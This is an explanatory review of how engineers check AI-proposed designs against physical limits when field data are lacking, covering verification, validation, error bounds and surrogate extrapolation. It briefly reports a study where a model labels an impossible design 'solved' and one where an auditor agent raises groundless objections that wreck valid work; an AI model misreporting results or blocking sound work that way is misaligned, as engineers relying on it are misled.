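# Checking AI-generated engineering designs against physical constraints when domain data are missing

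## What makes a design feasible, and what it means for domain data to be missing

Generative design is the use of algorithms to produce engineering designs, from brackets to electronic filters. Early programs followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. From about 2016, researchers increasingly trained neural networks on collections of existing designs instead. *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (2021), by Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed, reviews this shift. Users can now also describe in writing what a part must do, and a general-purpose language model will write a program that draws it in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The results can be good for familiar parts. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model designed a bracket to hold a motor in line with the screw it drives. The first saved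 version met all eight functional requirements, and its calculated misalignment under load was 0.0033 mm, within the 0.05 mm that the brief allowed.

An AI system can propose a machine, structure or circuit in a field that its training data barely cover, and describe it as confidently as a motor bracket, a part found throughout catalogues and textbooks. Without data from the field, an engineer can only partly check such a design. Forces must balance and energy must be conserved in every field, so an engineer can reject a design that breaks these rules before knowing much about the field's materials or history. But checking strength, friction, wear and service life requires measurements of the material or joint in question, and more computing does not produce those measurements where none exist.

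### Feasibility, with a shelf bracket as the example

*Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a benchmark paper, describes engineering design as turning requirements and constraints into tangible solutions. A requirement is something the customer asks for, such as a shelf bracket that holds 20 kg and sags no more than a few millimetres. A physical constraint is a condition that physics or materials impose regardless of what the customer wants. For example, the forces on the bracket must balance, and the stress in the steel must stay below the level that would bend it permanently. A design is feasible if it meets all its stated requirements and physical constraints and a workshop can build it.

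*EngiAgent* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a solution is feasible unless it violates an essential physical, logical or operational constraint, even if it doesn't spell out every detail. A design with a gap in its description therefore counts as feasible if no such violation is found, whereas under the stricter definition it stays undecided until somebody fills the gap.

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a single photograph of a real steel L-bracket held against a wall to a team of AI agents, which are language models that each carry out one step of a job with software tools. From the photograph, the agents estimated a bar 25 mm wide and 2.5 mm thick, with arms 125 mm long. They assumed a shelf load of 200 N, the weight of about 20 kg, and a yield strength of 200 MPa, the stress beyond which the steel stays bent.

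The bracket fails the strength check. A load spread evenly along the arm acts as if it sat at the middle, so the bending moment at the corner is 200 × 125/2 = 12,500 N·mm. The bar's section modulus, which measures its resistance to bending, is width × thickness²/6, or 26 mm³. Dividing the moment by the modulus gives a stress of 480 MPa, 2.4 times the yield strength. The bracket also sags too much, by a computed 10.8 mm at the tip against a limit of 2.5 mm. Sag is proportional to load, so the bracket can carry at most 46 N, less than 5 kg, within that limit.

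Feasibility covers several questions, and the answers differ for the bracket. The 480 MPa figure determines whether the design is physically possible, because a bar of that steel and size cannot carry 200 N at that reach without bending permanently. Whether the bracket performs as required depends on what the customer asked for. The same bracket is sound at 40 N but still fails to meet the needs of a customer who wants 200 N. The sag limit, the arm length divided by 50, is a convention, and a shelf that droops 4 mm is still physically possible.

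The agents proposed doubling the thickness to 5 mm, which cuts the sag to 1.55 mm and the stress to 157 MPa. That is below yield but still above the 133 MPa that a safety factor of 1.5 allows. The repair must also be manufacturable, and the stress figure doesn't show whether a workshop can bend 5 mm bar around a 3 mm inner radius without cracking it. The agents' static analysis of a new bracket doesn't cover durability either, including rust and screws that work loose over ten years.

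Benchmarks of AI-written CAD show how often a design passes one of these checks and fails another. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models released between 2025 and early 2026. Of 2,400 generated programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, and 58.1% of those solids broke at least one stated requirement or manufacturing rule. The manufacturing rules were modest, requiring walls at least 1 mm thick and holes at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their width. Code from newer models almost always runs. In *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark of assemblies with several components, GPT-6 Astra's code ran for 99.06% of designs, but only 57.55% met the combined requirements. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing their percentages does not measure progress. Both show that a CAD model opening without error is weak evidence that the part will work.

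### Verification, validation and the programs that do the checking

A computer check of a bracket solves equations that represent it, and the check can fail because the program solves them badly or because they don't describe the bracket well enough. Verification tests whether the program solved the chosen equations correctly, which requires no measurements. Validation tests whether those equations describe the real object well enough, which does require measurements. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) repeats the engineer Patrick Roache's description of verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". A program can pass verification and still fail validation if it correctly solves the wrong equations.

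Wilke's agents did a fair amount of verification. Their software divides the part into a mesh of small elements, and they reran the main load case on a coarser mesh to see whether the results changed. The sag changed by 2.7%. The peak stress changed by 29% because it was at the edge of a screw hole, where the model's perfectly rigid fixing makes the computed stress rise as the mesh gets finer. The agents therefore disregarded that peak and used the 480 MPa from the hand calculation. They did all of this without the physical bracket, whereas validation would mean hanging known weights on it and measuring the sag.

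Validation also holds only for a particular model and a particular intended use, and verification has to come first, according to *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020), which draws on guidance from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the domain of validation as the region of inputs for which a program's results compare well with what engineers already know. A program can extrapolate beyond this region, as the standard notes, and it will still return numbers with as many decimal places as before.

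Reference data are measurements, test records or proven designs from the same field that an engineer can compare a new design against. NASA's term, "referent", is broader and also includes theory and more detailed simulations. The narrower definition is safer when domain data are missing, since two simulations can share a wrong assumption and therefore agree.

Solvers and simulators are programs that compute a design's behaviour from physical equations and measured constants. Engineers tend to say "solver" when the result is a single state, such as the stress in a loaded bracket, and "simulator" when the result unfolds over time, such as the flight of a drone. A solver needs the geometry, the material constants, the loads and how the part is supported. A simulator usually also needs a starting state and rules for friction, contact and control. A surrogate is a learned model that predicts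 what a simulator or test would return, faster but less reliably. It is trained on examples that pair designs with their results, and then needs only a description of the new design. An engineer can run a solver on a bracket unlike any earlier one if the equations and constants still hold for it, but a surrogate's predictions are based only on its training examples unless its builders write physics into it.

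### Three places where data can be missing

A missing domain is a field of engineering, or a range of conditions within one, that the model's training data leave out or barely cover. Such domains are common. Regenwetter and colleagues observed that engineering lacks the large, well-annotated public datasets of fields such as computer vision, and that its existing data cover the possible designs unevenly. They also noted that designers usually want something new, which leads them away from the designs the data cover.

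"There are no data" can mean that the data are missing from the model's training set, that the checker doesn't have them, or that no one has recorded them. Each problem needs a different remedy.

When information is missing only from the training data, it still exists in a standard or a supplier's datasheet, but the model never learned it. The remedy is grounding, which means tying the model's output to something outside the model, such as a solver, a document or an experiment. A retrieval program can find the datasheet and add it to the model's input, or the model can call a solver as a tool, and neither requires new measurements.

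A gap in the checker is a constant or an equation that the checking program lacks. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp encountered such gaps in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 full parts catalogues and asked it to choose components for a small quadcopter and a line-following robot, with fifteen designs for each. They then tested the designs against an explicit list of constraints, 34 for the quadcopter and 61 for the other robot. They could not verify any of the 30 designs as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven were undecidable because the catalogues lacked a property that the constraints referred to. Often the missing property was the power a motor can sustain continuously. A catalogue may list peak power instead, but the check cannot use that as a substitute.

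The 23 failures should be interpreted with care, because GPT-5.5 never saw the list of constraints and the list itself was not definitive. For the line-following robot, Wilhelm and colleagues compared their constraints with a set that an expert had developed independently. Of the 69 best designs under the expert's constraints, 29 satisfied theirs, and of the 34 best designs under theirs, 7 satisfied the expert's. The two sets differed most on battery endurance, because the expert counted all of the battery's listed energy as usable, while the other set used only a fraction of it and applied further losses. Driving a given robot until its battery runs out would show which assumption suits it, but more reasoning will not. Wilhelm and colleagues write that friction and drivetrain losses may also need experiments, however well the language model reasons.

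The shelf bracket has similar gaps. Wilke's agents had no data on how firmly the wall would hold the screws, so they tried three assumptions, and the computed peak stress ranged from 799 to 2,024 MPa, a factor of 2.5. (These peaks include the unreliable values at the screw holes, so the spread is a rough guide.) None of the three assumptions covered screws pulling out of plasterboard, a plausible way for a shelf to fall. Checking this bracket on a plasterboard wall would require an equation that the checker did not have and the pull-out strength of that screw in that board.

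Even the dimensions were guesses. The agents estimated that the bracket was 2.5 mm thick with 125 mm arms, but Wilke later measured 3.0 mm and 150 mm. Both estimates were a sixth too small, so the errors cancel in the simple formula for sag, which depends on the cube of the ratio of length to thickness. They do not cancel in the formula for stress, which gives 480 MPa with the estimates and 400 MPa with the measurements. The bracket fails either way, but in a closer case, errors that a ruler would have caught could have changed the result.

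The last kind of missing data is a measurement nobody has ever taken. For example, a bracket might be printed from a new blend of recycled plastic. Plastics slowly stretch under a steady load, and if no one has loaded this blend for more than a week, no document records how much it sags after ten years. Retrieval finds nothing and a solver can only run on an assumed constant, so someone has to test the material.

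A document can sometimes close a gap in the checker. For example, a motor's maker may know its continuous power and send the figure on request, but only because the maker once tested the motor on a bench. Gaps in the checker and gaps in the record both require measurement, and they differ in whether somebody has already done it.

### Out of distribution, and why fluency is no guide

A design problem is out of distribution when it is unlike the data a model learned from, so that the model's measured accuracy no longer applies. If a model answers 95% of the beam problems in a test correctly, that figure holds only for beams like those in the test. The idea resembles NASA's domain of validation, but the limits are harder to identify for a language model. An engineer can often write down the range of loads and temperatures over which tests have validated a solver, whereas hardly anyone outside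 the company that trained a language model can say what its training data cover.

Vyas and Stoev (2026) observe in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* that a language model can give a physically invalid answer as fluently and confidently as a valid one. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, 50 achievable design goals in five fields. Without outside help, it produced a valid design for 26 of them.

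Training is part of the explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper expects a model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training. It argues that later training does not fix this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. The paper's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, and much of engineering is not arbitrary. The bending formula, for example, appears in many texts and can be derived. The pull-out strength of one screw in one brand of board is much closer to an arbitrary fact. A model may therefore give the right formula and an invented constant in the same sentence.

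Asking the model how sure it is helps somewhat. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the replies by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, while five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right. A good model's stated probability is therefore useful on quiz questions, but none of these questions asked for an engineering design, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that such self-assessment degrades when the questions shift away from the training data. The form of the request also matters. In *Calculation and rejection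 diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang (2026) found that a model can recognise a design as impossible when asked only whether it is feasible, yet report the same design as "solved" when asked for a full answer.

For these reasons, Vyas and Stoev have ordinary physics code, rather than the language model, judge each design as "certified", "impossible" or "unknown". They state that a certificate covers only the equations in the code, so a certified design can still fail in the laboratory because of a force those equations omit.

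Several kinds of evidence bear on how much such checks can detect. Theory provides limits computed from physical law. Controlled experiments test models and checkers on problems with known answers, and case reports describe designs that scored well because of an error in the checker. In physical trials, people build the design, and some robots that passed in simulation have failed in these trials. Engineering codes and test programmes are also evidence, because engineers had to approve objects without precedent long before AI proposed any.

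## Theory: what physics can check without data from the domain

An engineer who receives a design from an unfamiliar field can begin with checks that need only the drawing and the units, then add assumptions one at a time. This order makes a failure easier to interpret. A design that fails a units check is wrong in any field, but if it fails a strength calculation, either the design is bad or the engineer assumed the wrong strength.

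### Checks in order of how little they assume

The units on both sides of an equation must agree. For example, a beam resting on a support at each end, with a load F at its centre, sags there by FL³/(48EI), where L is the span, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. The units of this expression reduce to a length. If a language model writes L² instead of L³, the units cancel completely, and a program that tracks units will reject the formula. But the model might also replace 48 with 3, the right number for a beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other. The units still agree, although the computed sag is sixteen times too large.

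Dimensional analysis uses units and proportions to work out how one quantity can depend on others. If a designer doubles every dimension of a proven footbridge, its weight grows eightfold but the area of each cross-section grows only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. This holds for steel, bamboo and materials nobody has tested, but it doesn't show whether the material can bear that stress.

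Checks of geometry and connectivity can find parts that overlap, loads with no path to a support and currents with no path back to the battery. They can also show that a mechanism will jam. In a four-bar linkage, four rigid bars form a loop with a pin at each corner. The shortest bar can turn a full circle only if its length plus that of the longest bar is no more than the other two lengths combined. A motor therefore can't spin a 40 mm crank in a loop with bars of 60, 70 and 120 mm, because 160 is more than 130. The four lengths are enough to reject the design, but they don't determine how fast the pins wear.

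Engineers can also check a design against conservation laws without material data. The forces on a part at rest must balance, and the current into each junction of a circuit must equal the current out. Energy must balance too, so a 50 Wh battery cannot run a 20 W pump for three hours, which takes 60 Wh. But the engineer has to count everything that crosses the system's boundary. A heat pump that draws 1 kW of electricity can deliver 3 kW of heat because it takes the other 2 kW from the outside air. If the engineer leaves out those 2 kW, the heat pump will seem to create energy.

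Some physical laws limit performance regardless of a design's details. Carnot's limit applies to heat engines, which take heat from a hot source, turn part of it into work and reject the rest to something colder. The fraction turned into work cannot exceed 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc and Th are the cold and hot temperatures in kelvin. An engine that runs on water at 90°C and rejects heat to air at 20°C can therefore reach at most 1 − 293/363, or about 19%. A design for such an engine with a stated efficiency of 25% is impossible. A stated efficiency of 15% is below the limit, but friction and heat leaks may still prevent the engine from reaching it.

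The Betz limit for wind turbines follows from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. A rotor slows the wind to a fraction x of its original speed, and the air passes through the rotor at the average of the two speeds. The rotor extracts a share ½(1 + x)(1 − x²) of the wind's power. This share peaks at 16/27, or 59%, when x = 1/3. An 8 m/s wind carries about 985 W through the area of a rotor 2 m across, so the rotor can deliver at most 584 W.

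The Carnot and Betz limits apply only to the kinds of machine they were derived for. A fuel cell is not a heat engine, so the Carnot limit does not apply to it. A flared duct around a turbine can draw in air from an area wider than the rotor, so the turbine can produce more than 59% of the power in the wind across the rotor's area alone. A checker that applies the wrong limit can reject sound designs, especially unusual ones.

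The most demanding step is to solve the full equations with previously measured constants. Some constants carry over well from one material to another. Nearly all steels have a stiffness of about 200 GPa, so an engineer can compute the sag of a beam in an unfamiliar steel with fair confidence. But yield stress varies several-fold between steels, so a strength calculation needs the particular alloy's value.

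### A beam with three verdicts

One example is a metal beam 50 mm wide and 100 mm deep that spans 4 m, rests freely on a support at each end and carries a load at its centre. The engineer does not know which alloy it is made of, only that its yield stress lies between 150 and 250 MPa.

As the load grows, the metal at the top and bottom surfaces yields first, and the yielding spreads inward until the whole section at midspan has yielded. The upper half is then in compression and the lower half in tension, each with a force equal to the yield stress times bh/2, where b is the width and h the depth. The forces act h/2 apart, so the largest moment the section can resist is Mp = yield stress × bh²/4. A central load P produces a moment of PL/4 at midspan, and the beam collapses when that moment reaches Mp, at P = 4Mp/L.

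For this beam, bh²/4 is 125,000 mm³. Mp therefore lies between 18.75 and 31.25 kN·m, and with a 4 m span the collapse load lies between 18.75 and 31.25 kN. A load of 15 kN passes, because even the weakest metal in the range can carry it. A load of 40 kN fails, because it would need a yield stress of 320 MPa, which is above the range. A load of 25 kN needs 200 MPa, which is inside the range, so the design stays undecided. Deciding it requires a tensile test to find out whether the metal yields above or below 200 MPa, since a finer mesh or a better solver would not provide that information.

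These verdicts cover only collapse in bending. The outer surface starts to yield at two thirds of the collapse load, which is 12.5 kN for the weakest metal, so a load of 15 kN might leave the beam permanently bent. Even without yielding, a steel beam would sag by about 24 mm at that load and an aluminium one by about 69 mm. An engineer who wants a safety factor of 1.5 against collapse can approve only 12.5 kN before the test. The calculation also leaves out the beam's own weight, which for steel has the same effect as a further 0.8 kN at the centre.

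The verdicts also depend on the assumed range of yield stress. If the alloy's yield stress could be as high as 350 MPa, a load of 40 kN would be undecided rather than impossible. The figures of 150 and 250 MPa come from knowledge of similar metals, and for a material unlike any known one, the engineer may have no defensible range.

### Checking a solver without measurements

An engineer can check the beam by hand, but a solver for a gearbox housing may handle millions of unknowns, so the solver itself also needs checking. In *Concepts and Practice of Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification*, Oberkampf (2014) distinguishes code verification, which tests the program and its algorithms, from solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result.

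*Verification, validation, and predictive capability in computational engineering and physics*, by Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, discusses a method of code verification called manufactured solutions. The tester picks an answer, works out which problem it solves and gives that problem to the program. For example, the equation −u″ = a describes the sag u of a stretched string under a load a. The tester might choose u = sin(πx) on a string of length 1. Differentiating twice gives the load a = π² sin(πx), and the program should return the sine curve for this load.

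A simple finite-difference solver gets the peak of the curve wrong by 0.0083 with ten intervals and by 0.0021 with twenty. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, as theory predicts for this method. A program with a wrong coefficient would usually approach the wrong curve or improve at the wrong rate.

Nobody has the exact answer for a real design, so the engineer refines the mesh and checks how much the result changes, as Wilke's agents did with the shelf bracket. The result can converge even if the equations are wrong.

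### Small residuals and large errors

An engineer can also check a computed answer by substituting it into the equations and calculating the residual, which is the amount left over. Many problems have the form Au = f. In a structure, f lists the loads, u lists the movements of its points, and the matrix A contains the stiffnesses that relate them. If a program returns v instead of the true answer u, the residual is r = f − Av, the part of the load that v leaves unbalanced. Because f = Au, the residual equals A(u − v). The error e = u − v is therefore A⁻¹r, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, and the size of the error is at most the size of A⁻¹ times the size of r.

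A solution can have a small residual and still contain a large error, as an example with two separate springs shows. One spring has a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm and carries 1,000 N, so it shortens by 1 mm. The other has a stiffness of 0.1 N/mm and carries nothing, so it doesn't move. A program gets the stiff spring right but reports that the soft one has moved 10 mm. That error is ten times the stiff spring's actual movement, but the unbalanced force is only 0.1 × 10 = 1 N, a thousandth of the applied load, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.1% would accept the answer.

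To turn a residual into an error bound, the engineer therefore needs to know how large A⁻¹ can be. *StablePDENet* (2026), which uses the same relation for learned solvers, explicitly assumes that the inverse is bounded. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (2025) states that if a problem has exactly one solution and that solution changes smoothly with the inputs, a suitable measure of the residual bounds the error from above and below. Classical solvers often come with such a guarantee. Neural solvers usually learn by reducing the residual at a finite set of points, and *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) warns that this alone does not ensure a small error.

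Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, measured how much the guarantee can vary. They studied neural operators, which are surrogates that take a whole function as input, such as the load along a string, and return a whole solution. For several trained operators, they computed a guaranteed limit on the residual at every point, including those between the training grid points.

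For the string equation −u″ = a, a bound on the residual gives a bound on the error, because the error obeys the same equation with the residual as its load. If the residual is nowhere larger than ε and the prediction is exact at both ends of a string of length L, the error is largest when the residual equals ε everywhere. It is then the parabola εx(L − x)/2, which peaks at εL²/8. Hsiang and colleagues add any error at the ends to this bound. Their operator had a residual of at most 0.11 and an error bound of 0.016, about five times the actual error of 0.003.

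The same method was of little use for the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibration. Near a resonance, a small force whose pattern matches the resonance produces a large motion, so A⁻¹ is very large. The residual was at most 0.28, but the method could only guarantee an error below about 18.03. The actual error was 0.0007. The bound has to allow for a residual that matches the resonance, and this one evidently did not. An engineer without the exact solution would know only the bound and could not accept the prediction, even though it was very accurate.

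Nonlinear equations make the missing constant harder to find. According to *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026), a residual bound certifies a prediction only when the engineer knows the stability margin independently, and a margin estimated from samples is not rigorous. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) derives computable lower and upper bounds on the error of physics-informed neural networks, which train directly on the equations. An engineer can use the lower bound to reject a prediction, but both bounds hold only for equations that meet stated conditions.

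### Neural solvers calibrated on residuals

Another approach gives a statistical guarantee instead of a worst-case one. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, use conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from a model's errors on a calibration set. Measuring those errors normally requires the true answers. They avoid this by scoring each prediction by its residual, which is zero for an exact solution.

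To calibrate the limit, the engineer draws a set of starting conditions, runs the neural solver on each and computes the residuals. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest residual. The residual of a new prediction then has at least a 90% chance of staying within that limit, provided the new starting condition comes from the same distribution as the calibration set. The limit can apply to each point separately or to the whole field at once. When it applies to the whole field, the engineer can reject a prediction that exceeds it and run a conventional solver instead. Gopakumar and colleagues tested the method on waves, fluid flow and plasma in fusion reactors.

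The guarantee covers the residuals of predictions, and Gopakumar and colleagues state that it does not extend to the physical quantities themselves. An engineer can learn how badly the solver tends to break the equation, but not how far its pressures or temperatures are from the truth. The main method also ignores boundary conditions. A solver that returned zero everywhere would satisfy the wave equation perfectly and receive a limit of zero, even though it failed to predict the wave.

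The method still has an advantage when domain data are missing, because calibrating it requires no solved examples. An engineer can repeat the calibration on starting conditions from the new field, as long as the equation and its constants are right for that field. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a complementary method that gives intervals on the predicted quantity and uses the residual to adjust their width. These intervals are closer to what a designer wants, but calibrating them requires true solutions for comparison.

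### What no equation supplies

All these methods take the equations and their constants as given. Several factors that determine whether a machine works must be measured in tests or taken from records, however good the mathematics is.

Strength is the missing constant in the beam example. It depends on the metal's grain, impurities and flaws, so engineers measure it by pulling samples apart. A block on a ramp starts to slide when the tangent of the slope angle exceeds the friction coefficient, but that coefficient also has to be measured because it depends on both surfaces, their finish and any grease between them.

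The basic equations of turbulence are known, but simulating every eddy around a full-size object takes too much computing power. Engineers average the flow instead, which leaves them with more unknowns than equations. To solve for the extra unknowns, they add a turbulence closure, a formula with coefficients fitted to experiments. The closure may work poorly in flows unlike those in the experiments.

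In fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, a small error in stress causes a large error in predicted life. In many smooth metal samples, life falls with roughly the tenth power of stress, so a stress 10% higher than expected shortens life by about 60%. The exponent comes from tests. Corrosion rates depend on the water, salt and neighbouring metals at the site, and tolerances depend on the workshop. The strength of the beam above varies with the square of its depth, so making it 2 mm too shallow reduces its collapse load by 4%.

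Finally, an analysis includes only the failures that somebody thought of. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady push of the wind. In November 1940, a wind of about 64 km/h set the deck twisting until it broke up. The collapse was consistent with known mechanics, but the designers had not checked for twisting of that kind.

### Material models held to physical rules

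A language model could try to supply part of what is missing by proposing a material's constitutive model, the law that gives its stress for any deformation. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, had language models write such laws for rubber, human brain tissue and pig skin. Each law was a small neural network that engineers then fit to measurements. A Creator agent wrote the code for each network, and an Inspector agent audited it against nine physical rules. One rule requires that an undeformed sample store no energy, and another that deforming a sample and returning it to its original shape neither create nor destroy energy.

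Experts can design these networks to obey most of the rules automatically. *Automating modeling in mechanics* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, describes how computing the stress from a single energy function keeps a network consistent with thermodynamics. But code from a language model has this property only if the model wrote it correctly, so Tacke and colleagues ran separate numerical tests over a wide sample of deformations. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles, 95% of finished laws passed every test, compared with 90% without the Inspector. With Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, 60% passed, compared with 47% without the Inspector. The Kimi figure rose to 83% when the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself.

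A failed test proves a violation by providing a counterexample, but a pass shows only that no violation occurred in the sampled deformations. One of the nine rules, about extreme changes in volume, was satisfied automatically because Tacke and colleagues treated every material as incompressible.

An auditor that relies on its own judgement can also do harm. In another experiment on synthetic rubber, the instructions named the nine rules without explaining them. The Opus Creator working alone still passed 83% of the time, but adding the Inspector reduced the pass rate to zero. The Inspector raised objections about rules that the laws already satisfied. In response, the Creator added a term for changes in volume, which in all 30 laws broke the rule that the material must behave the same in every direction. Access to the numerical tests raised the pass rate to 90%.

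The networks extrapolated well, but on an easy case. The synthetic rubber follows one smooth elastic formula throughout, which Tacke and colleagues knew, so they could compute the true stress at any deformation. They trained the networks on three ways of stretching the rubber and tested them on deformations between and beyond those. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, whereas an expert-designed network showed small errors, well under 5%, far from its training data. A real rubber, however, may soften or tear outside the tested range, which no elastic law would predict.

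A law can also obey the physical rules and still be inaccurate. The best Opus law for brain tissue passed every test, yet it accounted for only 45% of the variation in the tension measurements, compared with 96% for the best expert design, which used a different description of the deformation. Conversely, *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes an unconstrained formula that fitted its data closely but implied an unstable material. The same paper compares its own rubber law with the standard Ogden model beyond seven times the original length. The Ogden model allows the rubber to stretch without limit, while the new law makes it stiffen until it locks. Determining which one describes a particular rubber requires a test at that stretch.

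### Whether anyone can validate a model

A more general argument is that agreement with data can never prove a model right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, claim that verifying or validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible. They use both words in a stronger sense than engineers do. They take "verification" to mean establishing that a model is true, and they object to "validation" when it implies that a model accurately represents reality. Their examples are groundwater and nuclear waste sites, but they regard the principles as general.

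Their argument begins with the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because the meanings of its symbols are fixed. A groundwater model is open because its inputs come from incomplete measurements at a few places, often at a much smaller scale than the model uses, and the measurements themselves involve assumptions. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of these assumptions. If it succeeds, a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled, as they did in the sag of Wilke's shelf bracket.

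A false model can make true predictions, so it is a logical fallacy to conclude that a model is true because its prediction came true. Oreskes and colleagues apply this to every kind of test, including laboratory experiments. They regard matching a solver to an exact mathematical solution as benchmarking, which does not show whether either describes the real object. A model that matches the past well may also still forecast badly. They cite a review of five hydrological forecasts, none of which proved accurate when researchers later compared them with events. In their view, observations can confirm a model to some degree, and models are most useful for exploring possibilities and showing where more data would help.

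The dispute has lasted partly because the two sides mean different things by "validation". Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that one can only invalidate a model. The hydrologists de Marsily, Combes and Goblet replied that they did not want certainty and would settle for "engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues, who quote this reply, called it honest but added that the public would react to it very differently than to a claim that a model is "verified".

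Engineers use "validation" in a narrower sense, to mean measuring a model's error without claiming that the model is true, as Oberkampf explained to geoscientists in 2014. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, describe how to estimate a prediction's uncertainty due to both natural variation and lack of knowledge. Separating verification from validation can also help locate a fault, but *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, argues that in complex, opaque simulations the two can become so entangled that nobody can tell a coding error from an unsuitable model.

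These replies accept the logical point but require less than proof, which is reasonable for many manufactured objects. An engineer can order twenty beams from the same mill, test samples of the metal and load several beams until they collapse. A hydrologist has far less control over an aquifer. The error measured in the beam tests is a fair guide to the next beam from that mill, but a much weaker guide to a beam of a new alloy, or to the same beam after ten years in salt water. When domain data are missing, the engineer is closer to the hydrologist's position, because the inputs are uncertain and there are few past results to compare with.

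Rejecting a design is easier than approving one, but both depend on assumptions. The 40 kN load is impossible only if the yield stress is below 320 MPa, which a single tensile test can check. Approving 15 kN requires assuming that the beam has no hidden crack, the supports will hold, and no other kind of failure comes first.

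## Theory and tests: why learned predictions fail far from their training data

Engineers use surrogates to rank thousands of candidates when a solver would take too long, and generative models to propose new designs, often to match a requested performance. Both are most accurate for designs like those in their training data, but an engineer working in a domain without training data needs them for different designs. Similarly, load tests on one batch of beams are a weak guide to beams of a new alloy.

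### Why new designs are the hardest to predict

The sag of a beam under a given central load grows with the cube of its span. Suppose an engineer doesn't know this and fits a quadratic curve to measurements on spans of 1 to 2 m. The curve is accurate to 5% within that range, but it understates the sag by 42% at 6 m and predicts almost eight times the true sag at 0.5 m. The good fit between 1 and 2 m gives little warning of either error. A neural network can fit the measured range even more closely, but its prediction for a 6 m beam still depends on the kind of curve its structure tends to produce. An engineer who knows the cubic rule can predict the other beams from one measured beam, as long as they stay slender and elastic.

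*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) is mainly about proteins, but much of its argument applies to any design method based on machine learning. To reach a performance that nobody has seen before, a program must extrapolate to designs away from its training data, where its predictions are least reliable. An engineer who trusts those predictions too much is "likely to design rubbish". The difficulty grows with the novelty of the design. A learned model may be able to predict the performance of a bracket slightly lighter than any in its data, but probably not that of a bracket that works on a different principle.

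The engineer could try to prepare the model for the new designs by giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble them, but those designs aren't known until the model has guided the search. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest retraining the model repeatedly as the search moves. The drawback is that fewer examples carry most of the weight as the search moves further from the training data.

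### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the design with the best predicted performance adds error even if every prediction is unbiased. Suppose a surrogate predicts the load that each of 100 brackets can carry. All of them can actually carry 10 kN, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 kN. The engineer picks the bracket with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest positive error because the brackets are equally strong.

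The size of that error follows from the normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that all 100 are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.9931, at x = 2.46. The largest error is sometimes much higher than 2.46 but rarely much lower, so its average is slightly higher, at 2.51. On average, the surrogate therefore predicts that the chosen bracket will carry about 12.5 kN, although it carries 10 kN.

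Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where managers rank options by estimated value. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, choosing among three equally good options leads to an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. The figure rises to 1.54 for ten options and 3.24 for a thousand. However, similar designs tend to share errors, so a thousand variations on one bracket behave like fewer independent candidates.

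Real differences between the candidates reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler replaced some of their simulated figures in a 2007 correction but kept this finding. For example, if the strengths of the 100 brackets also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 kN, the highest prediction is about 3.5 kN above the average strength, and on average half of that difference is real.

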